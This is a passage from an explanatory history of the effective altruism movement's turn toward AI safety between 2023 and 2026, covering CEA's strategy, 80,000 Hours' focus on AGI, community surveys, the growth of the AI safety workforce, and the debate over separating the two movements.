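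Jessica McCurdy, also on CEA's groups team, wrote *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS should you be* (2023) as a companion to Jeyapragasan's post. She was unsure whether effective altruism or AI safety groups were better, and deliberately emphasised reasons against switching to AI safety. She wrote that the successful AI safety groups were about a year old and at top universities, with unusually talented organisers and a lot of resources. She thought an excellent effective altruism group might produce more AI safety researchers than a mediocre AI safety group, since AI safety organisers need to know the subject. She added that badly informed students could put off professors.

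McCurdy thought one kind of student group could easily displace another, as effective altruism groups had replaced almost all the groups once formed around 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. In *Why You Should Become a University Group Organizer*, an organiser later reported that many effective altruism groups had shrunk or closed. After talking to other organisers, the writer blamed much of this on a "brain drain" to AI safety groups. This is hearsay, but it matches what McCurdy and Gledhill had feared.

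Students in general EA groups were also moving towards AI. A former president of one such group wrote in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* that every highly engaged effective altruist they knew had settled on AI safety as the most pressing problem. AI safety groups also spread beyond a few elite American and British universities. A commenter on *AI Safety University Organizing* had helped start one at the University of Buenos Aires, where a faculty member sent the group's emails and attended most sessions.

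### CEA waits for a chief executive

CEA was between leaders in 2023, and Chris Leong, who had posted the Metaculus forecasts in March, saw a chance to influence its next strategy. In *CEA Should Invest in Helping Altruists Navigate Advanced AI*, he proposed courses, talks and debates on what AI meant for every cause, perhaps as the theme for a single year. For example, global health workers could ask whether to prefer quick benefits to slow ones, and animal advocates could consider how AI would affect meat substitutes. He also wanted CEA to cover the possibility of an AI bubble.

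One commenter feared that people in global health would feel less welcome if CEA suggested that their work might be irrelevant. The commenter argued that CEA could not represent the whole movement while treating some of its causes as second-rate. Leong replied that helping people reach accurate views mattered more than making them feel they belonged. Another reader wanted CEA to campaign for a worldwide moratorium on AGI, but the first commenter thought CEA's links to Bankman-Fried would make it easy for opponents to attack.

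In July, CEA (2023) said that any major change of strategy would have to wait for its new chief executive. It expected more of the community's attention and resources to go to AI safety, and was considering a large conference on existential risk or AI safety, support for some AI safety groups, and help with communications. CEA had not committed to any of these, and said its priorities had not changed. One reader was relieved that CEA had acknowledged its growing interest in AI safety. There had long been rumours of this interest, while CEA's website still listed AI safety among the things it did not focus on.

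CEA's groups team later opened its programme for student organisers to AI safety groups as a trial, because no other organisation was coordinating that kind of help. Longterm Wiki's summary of the team's work in 2023–24 also lists efforts to incubate AI safety groups.

### What members thought

The FTX survey team surveyed the community again between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024. It recruited on the Forum and emailed people who had taken the previous survey and agreed to further contact. The 398 respondents' average satisfaction with the community was 6.77 out of 10, compared with 6.99 in late 2022. Among those the team could match across both surveys, satisfaction fell by 0.41 points, though the margin of error almost included no change.

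Respondents remembered being less satisfied just after the FTX collapse than when they were surveyed. Those matched to their earlier answers remembered a satisfaction of 6.9, but had reported 7.4 at the time. They may have been thinking of early 2023, after more scandals, so satisfaction could have fallen further and then partly recovered.

The team also asked what made people dissatisfied, and 304 answered. Of these, 22% cited how the movement chose its causes as a very important reason, 20% cited its leadership, 19% diversity and inclusion, and 18% scandals. Too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism was a very important reason for 16%, or about 49 people. Most of their complaints were also counted under the choice of causes, so the 16% and 22% overlap. The category also combines complaints about AI with complaints about longtermism, which had annoyed some members well before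 2023.

The sample may have been more or less satisfied than the movement as a whole. People recruited outside the email list were less satisfied, perhaps because the Forum post also advertised a survey about harassment. But people who had left in disgust were unlikely to answer. The survey gives some support to Jeyapragasan's point about the name, since 31% of respondents had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects.

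The larger 2024 survey of effective altruists found little sign of a backlash against the shift to AI. Average satisfaction was 7.11, against 7.16 in the main 2022 survey, and people who gave AI a higher priority tended to be more satisfied. About 35% considered AI a top priority, and 30% global health. On average, respondents would have given 35% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, 37% to people alive now or soon, and 24% to animals. Support for AI had been growing since the surveys first included it, so members did not suddenly turn to AI in 2023. The most engaged members leaned further towards longtermism, which may help explain why the movement's organisations shifted faster than its members did.

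### 80,000 Hours makes its choice

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but had continued to research other careers. It now thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It wanted to help people influence AI before governments and companies settled the rules.

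The charity kept its existing articles on other causes online and still listed other roles on its job board, though with a higher bar. But it would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI and probably publish no new articles about them. Pandemics remained within its scope where AI made them more dangerous. The charity admitted that this approach was a bet and that other causes would become more neglected. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it added that not everyone trying to maximise their impact should work on AI.

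One of the objectors worked on AI full-time and agreed that it was probably the most pressing problem, but thought there was still too much uncertainty for the movement's central organisations to commit to one cause, especially a charity that attracted people by appealing to a general wish to do good. They noted that around 30% of effective altruists had said they would not have got involved if the movement had not focused on their top cause. A staff member replied that an organisation should act on its beliefs, and that 80,000 Hours had been talking about the change for more than a year. Another staff member accepted that the organisation might lose some of its audience but hoped to gain older people who responded to urgency.

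Other readers wanted the new project to have its own name, because smaller organisations could not easily replace a careers service that had built up trust over thirteen years of work. 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and did not rule one out, but thought its existing site failed to convey how urgent AI had become. For advice on other causes, such as malaria, it pointed to two smaller services, Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers.

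It is hard to tell whether 80,000 Hours' new focus has worked. Its *Half-year update* for late 2025 reports growth to 50 staff and about 181 newly discovered job placements through its job board, but those placements do not show whether people chose better careers because of the new focus. Website visits fell, which the charity attributed mainly to its cuts to marketing aimed at newsletter subscribers. In May 2026, 80,000 Hours (2026) still considered AI the most pressing problem "by a considerable margin" and described itself as part of the effective altruism ecosystem. It also said it would change course if it no longer believed AI was the most pressing problem.

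80,000 Hours gave recent AI progress and the possibility of AGI by 2030 as the reasons for its decision, though the 2023 turn towards AI may have made that decision easier. The FTX collapse may even have slowed the decision, since 80,000 Hours had only interim leadership for a long period afterwards and did not appoint a permanent chief executive until January 2024.

### More people in AI safety

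The number of people working on AI safety grew quickly over the same period. One estimate for 2022 was 300 full-time staff in technical research and 100 in other work, such as policy and advocacy. In September 2025, the same estimator put the figures at about 600 and 500 respectively. The total therefore grew by roughly 40% a year, close to the rate that Lawsen's critic had assumed.

These numbers are rough. They cover people at organisations known for AI safety. A researcher at one university centre said its entry was far too low, and someone at another centre thought only about a quarter of its listed staff belonged on the list. The technical list also includes one organisation twice.

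Much of this growth would probably have happened without the events of 2023. A trend fitted to the 2022 data had predicted 484 technical staff by 2025, and growth to that level would account for more than half of the increase. Student groups were also under way before ChatGPT, since those that McCurdy described as about a year old in June 2023 must have started around mid-2022. Organisations founded in 2023 or later employed nearly 40% of the people in the 2025 count, but governments created the two largest, the UK's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office, which had about 125 staff between them. The wider alarm about AI in 2023 probably did more to create such jobs than anything on the Forum, although the movement had trained some of the people who could fill them.

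The field was still small in 2026. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone focused on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Using a broader definition, 80,000 Hours put the number of people working to make advanced AI go well at a few thousand.

By spring 2026, employers no longer lacked beginners, but they were short of senior researchers to supervise them, people to run organisations, and policy staff who understood the technology. According to a review of hiring from that spring, research fellowships were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates that year, about twice the total number of staff counted in 2025, even though many fellowships accepted fewer than 3% of applicants. Employers increasingly wanted juniors who could work independently. Someone who had started a good PhD in 2023 might have learned to do that by 2026,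 which gives Lawsen's advice some support in hindsight.

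## Should effective altruism and AI safety separate?

By March 2023, some of effective altruism's leaders were discussing whether AI safety still belonged in the movement. Some people who favored separation wanted AI safety projects to drop the effective altruism name and the arguments that came with it. Others wanted separate student groups and conferences, separate funding, or a field in which most people had never been effective altruists. These changes can happen independently. For example, a student group can call itself an AI safety group while effective altruists run it with money from Open Philanthropy.

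### Berger's working group

Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy with Karnofsky, convened a working group on the question that month. He invited Claire Zabel and James Snowden from Open Philanthropy, Max Dalton and Nicole Ross from CEA, Niel Bowerman from 80,000 Hours, and MacAskill. Another Open Philanthropy employee organised the work and took part. The group considered whether the movement should recruit less in the name of effective altruism and more for particular causes.

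The group met only twice, partly because its members struggled to find disagreements that would change what anyone did. They exchanged memos, gathered a little evidence on how the FTX collapse had affected the movement's reputation, and finished with an anonymous survey.

Nearly all the respondents wanted a moderate shift towards recruiting for particular causes. On a scale where 5 meant keeping the current balance and 10 meant recruiting only for particular causes, most answers were between 6 and 8, with a single 3. They agreed that CEA should replace one of its three annual conferences with one on existential risk or AI risk, mainly because they would learn something from trying it. Nobody wanted to abandon the term "effective altruism". On average, they rated the damage to its brand 4.5 out of 10, where 5 meant moderate and 10 catastrophic.

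They were split on other changes. Three of the eight wanted to remove "EA" from the Forum's name ("MoreGood" was one suggestion), and three thought CEA should stop holding general effective altruism conferences and run only cause-specific ones. Six thought a significant part of the movement's outreach played down how much existential risk motivated it, and that this was a problem. If they were right, recruiting openly for AI safety would be more honest and possibly more effective.

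The decision with the most money behind it came from Open Philanthropy, whose team for longtermist community building expected to spend a larger share of its budget on particular causes and a smaller share on effective altruism. The team had started this shift before the group met, and it still planned to fund effective altruism groups.

An organiser from the New York group objected that nobody who worked with local members every day had taken part. The organiser had seen hundreds of people move through the movement, and feared that funders would replace groups built over years with new single-cause ones. The organiser argued that an established city group could run AI programmes better than a newcomer, just as CEA's events team could run a better conference on existential risk than a new organisation could. This argument favours having existing organisations run separate events over creating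 separate organisations. It probably applies better to cities than to universities, since at MIT a new AI safety group had quickly attracted more applicants than the effective altruism group.

### A movement of its own

MacAskill made the best-known case for separation that summer, in the discussion of *University EA Groups Need Fixing*. He had felt social pressure to hold certain beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. He could see how this pressure got worse in local groups, where organisers can count new AI safety researchers much more easily than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions.

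His best guess was that AI safety was now big enough to have its own movement. Global health and farm animal welfare had movements that did not depend on effective altruism, whereas AI safety had largely developed within it. If AI safety had its own organisations, effective altruism could go back to asking how to do the most good, with several possible answers. Otherwise, he feared that AI safety would "end up eating EA". He was very worried about AI and wanted far more resources to go to it. But he thought effective altruism would still be valuable if AI progress slowed, if the case for AI safety turned out to be wrong, or if AI attracted so much attention that it was no longer neglected.

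Tom Barnes made a similar proposal in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* (2023), though he called it rough speculation. He wanted AI safety to grow among AI researchers, and effective altruism to grow in other causes and as a movement in its own right. Effective altruists would then be one group among many in AI safety, as they already were in global health.

One commenter compared effective altruism to a university, which people leave once they have learned what they need, but which still matters because new students keep arriving. Another worried that people focused on global health would leave first if AI took over the movement's events, because they had plenty of other places to go. Effective altruists had spent about $400 million on global health in 2021, compared with nearly $70 billion of international health aid. Some people had already told this commenter at conferences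 that they were unsure they still belonged. Someone else had applied to a conference in Boston only after asking whether enough attendees would share their interest in global health. The organisers expected about 10% to focus on it. These are anecdotes, and nobody supplied the attendance data that one commenter asked for.

One supporter of a broad movement rejected MacAskill's remedy. They had come to AI safety through the principles of effective altruism, and thought that pushing the work of people like them out of the movement would betray those principles. Effective altruists had also taken AI seriously before most others did, which the supporter saw as a reason to invest more in the movement. The supporter was happy for others to build an AI safety movement that never mentioned effective altruism, but thought it "obviously backwards" to protect effective altruism by taking away its money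 and organisers.

MacAskill and this critic disagreed less than it seemed. Both welcomed outsiders working on AI, and neither wanted effective altruists working on AI to leave the movement. They differed over organisations, and therefore over money. A separate AI safety movement would give effective altruism more room only if it brought in new donors and organisers. If both movements drew on Open Philanthropy's budget for community building, as seemed likely in 2023, one could grow at the other's expense.

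### Three surveys in 2023

In August and September 2023, CEA staff surveyed three groups before the Meta Coordination Forum, an invitation-only meeting for people working to build the movement. Of the 45 invitees, 41 answered. On average, they thought 47% of the movement's resources over the next five years should go to reducing existential risk from AI, 14% to helping people in the near term and 12% to animals. They also rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

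| Statement | What it would separate | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety should include many more people who are not into effective altruism | People | 5.7 |
| Most AI safety outreach should leave out effective altruism's ideas and framework | Names | 5.4 |
| The top 20 universities should have separate student groups | Groups | 5.4 |
| Cause-specific conferences should replace all three general ones | Events | 3.1 |
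| Most effective altruism outreach should discuss AI safety | Nothing | 5.6 |

The last row shows that the separation would be one-sided. The invitees wanted newcomers to effective altruism to hear about AI safety, but also wanted people to be able to enter AI safety without hearing about effective altruism. That might help AI safety grow, but would do little to give effective altruism the independence MacAskill wanted.

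These answers cannot independently confirm the working group's conclusions, because all seven of its members named above were also on the published list of invitees. The organisers warned that the results reflected only the views of people who had accepted an invitation. In an anonymous follow-up with 23 responses, invitees rated how far their organisations deferred to Open Philanthropy's priorities at 4.4 out of 7.

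The second survey, which Justen, Base and Li ran for CEA, went to 54 AI safety experts at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood Research, and 19 replied. It asked what share of the movement's resources should go to AI safety over the next one to two years, and told respondents to assume the current share was 30%. Answers ranged from about 20% to about 100%. One expert who answered about 25% was unimpressed by how the field was using additional resources.

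Most of the experts agreed that organisations with an effective altruism brand should drop it if they wanted to contribute to AI safety. But most also thought that involvement in effective altruism generally improved people's AI safety work, because it encouraged clear reasoning and sensible priorities. The experts were evenly split on whether AI safety workers outside the movement saw it favourably. Justen and colleagues noted that CEA was less likely to know experts who thought the movement made AI safety work worse, so the survey probably overstates the movement's benefits.

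CEA also invited ordinary members to respond, but publicised the survey in only one Forum post. Michel Justen reported 36 responses and thought they probably did not represent the community. Many respondents wanted AI safety to remain distinct from effective altruism, and some suggested an equivalent of CEA for it. Others thought AI safety should stay together with the other causes so people could learn from one another. Members averaged 4.1 out of 7, and the invitees 4.7, when asked whether to focus more on building particular fields than on building effective altruism.

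A year later, Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* had 25 respondents from that year's meeting. They still strongly agreed that AI safety should include many outsiders, that top universities should have separate groups, and that most AI outreach should avoid effective altruism's framework. But agreement that the movement should promote AI safety more than its other ideas had dropped by more than a point on the seven-point scale, the only statistically significant change among the AI questions.

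The average share of resources for AI was now 27%, and even the highest answers, at about 45%, were slightly below the previous year's average. Much of this difference may come from the method, since the 2024 question was about money alone and offered a longer list of causes. The organisers had also chosen that year's attendees with branding and funding decisions in mind, and Rethink Priorities warned that the fall in support for promoting AI might reflect the change in attendees.

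### CEA chooses principles first

CEA tried the conference that Berger's group had recommended, an EA Global on global catastrophic risks in the San Francisco Bay Area. But CEA did not break up or become an AI safety organisation. In August 2024 its new chief executive, Zach Robinson, announced that it would put effective altruism's principles ahead of any single cause. He named four principles: helping more people is better than helping fewer, people should try to find out what is true rather than defend their existing views, they should consider everyone's interests impartially, and they have to make choices because resources are limited.

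Robinson gave his own career as evidence. A friend spent years trying to interest him in AI safety without mentioning effective altruism, and he dismissed AI safety as a delusion of privileged people in technology. He changed his mind only after working at Open Philanthropy and talking to people who shared his values, many of whom were vegan and gave 10% of their income to the global poor. He also thought a community of people who reconsider their priorities would adapt better, for instance if the welfare of digital minds became a pressing problem, than one built only to make AI safe. He thought the causes could help each other too, as when AI safety campaigners sought advice from animal advocates who had experience getting companies to change.

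He took the case for splitting up seriously, since a scandal in AI safety could hurt animal advocates who had nothing to do with it, and specialists might build more expertise and better relationships on their own. He concluded that general and specialist community building should both exist, and that CEA should do the general kind.

CEA was not neutral between causes, however. At its 2023 conferences, a third of the main-stage content covered topics common to all causes. Of the rest, 64% was about existential risk, 21% about global health and 15% about animals. Most of CEA's money came from the Open Philanthropy team concerned with catastrophic risks, which made it hard for CEA to give other causes equal room even if it wanted to. Robinson thought it would probably be wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare, and he hoped to find more varied funders. He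 also described how surveys of the movement's leaders could reinforce themselves. CEA might use them to justify a focus on existential risk, then invite more people from that field to the next meeting and survey them.

In March 2025, Robinson and Oscar Howie, CEA's chief of staff, confirmed that CEA would remain one organisation under the same name. When 80,000 Hours shifted its focus to AGI that month, CEA told Forum readers that its own approach had not changed. The number of people using CEA's programmes had fallen moderately in 2023 and 2024, but Robinson and Howie's *Building sustainable momentum* reports that it grew by 20 to 25% in 2025. Effective altruism could therefore still grow under its own name while AI safety recruited separately, although these figures do not show how many of the newcomers came because of AI.

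### Has the separation gone too far?

By 2025 some effective altruists thought the movement was losing too many of its people and ideas to AI safety. One writer illustrated this with a fictionalised retreat held by a local group that had adopted a neutral name. Only three or four of the 25 people there were vegan or vegetarian, and a talk about earning money to give away left the audience politely puzzled. The writer had also met people who had completed an AI safety course from the training organisation BlueDot but seemed unaware that anyone was worried about existential risk.

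The writer mainly feared that AI safety organisations would play down their real aims to gain influence, and then forget those aims. A commenter described three ways this could happen. An organisation might keep gathering influence and never use it, hire outsiders who gradually changed its goals, or start seeking the approval of people who did not care about existential risk. The writer accepted that AI safety needed broad alliances and saw no crisis yet. A few anecdotes cannot show that organisations have drifted, but they suggest a drawback to the popular idea of recruiting more outsiders, since a group that stops explaining why it exists has less reason to expect new members to share its purpose.

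MacAskill returned to the subject in October 2025, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. By then AI safety had its own institutions, much as he had wanted in 2023, but he found effective altruism "intellectually adrift". Some people in AI safety treated it as a legacy movement that could fade away, while others wanted it to go back to global health, animals and giving. He proposed a broader mission for the movement as a "third way" between these views. He suggested that topics outside the usual causes make up at least 30% of its teaching, and that about 15% of its people work on them, with that share rising over time.

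He argued for keeping effective altruism groups at universities. He reasoned that a typical member is about 20 and needs three years before contributing much to AI safety, so somebody who joined in 2025 would start in 2028 at the earliest. If AGI comes soon, that leaves little time for safety research, but questions such as who should hold power afterwards would still matter. His best guess was that universities should have both effective altruism and AI safety groups where possible, with shared events. He admitted that he knew little about how groups worked day to day, and that AI safety groups might recruit unusually well while interest in AI was booming.

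In a personal memo, the web director at 80,000 Hours also argued for keeping some of the connection, with the charity's website continuing to teach effective altruism's ideas and encourage people to get involved in the movement. When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it told Forum readers that its relationship with effective altruism had not changed.

In March 2026, Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, announced a project to revive effective altruism's in-person communities. He contrasted a professional AI safety "field", where people are expected to do little more than work on the problem, with a "community" whose members are expected to think through what a better world would be. He called building the field a worthwhile experiment, but argued that after FTX it had become "the only lifeboat in a storm" and that too few people were left to question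 the movement's aims.

A commenter doubted that one programme could still suit everyone, because half the potential audience thought AI was the most important thing happening and half thought it was overhyped. Reardon replied that effective altruism should be where people work out what they believe about such questions. Another commenter, who worked on a different cause, said they had less and less reason to attend the movement's conferences because few people there could help with their work. They also said that money for projects outside AI had "dried up", but withdrew the phrase after someone pointed out that Coefficient Giving had added $175 million to its existing $100 million for GiveWell in 2026. They still found fewer grants and fellowships for individuals.

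Harri Besceli, who had worked at CEA until March 2026, criticised its strategy that May in *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA*. He liked putting principles first but thought that in practice CEA was pursuing growth. When he ran its grants for local groups between 2018 and 2021, he had judged the groups mainly by whether their members took jobs that seemed likely to have a large impact. This gave organisers a reason to steer people towards careers CEA approved of, even while offering them open-ended advice. If the purpose was to recruit for AI safety, he wrote, it would be more honest to do so directly. CEA's head of growth replied that a question helps no one if nobody acts on it, and that CEA needed some way to measure action, however imperfect.

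In the same discussion, one reader argued that Anthropic, the AI company, had become the real centre of effective altruism, and feared that the movement would end up mainly recruiting for it. Another replied that Anthropic offered only a tiny fraction of the jobs 80,000 Hours recommended, but agreed that it might become the movement's main source of money if it sold shares to the public. Many effective altruists hoped to use that money for global health and animals as well as AI safety. If they do, effective altruism and AI safety could both depend on Anthropic's share price even after separating.
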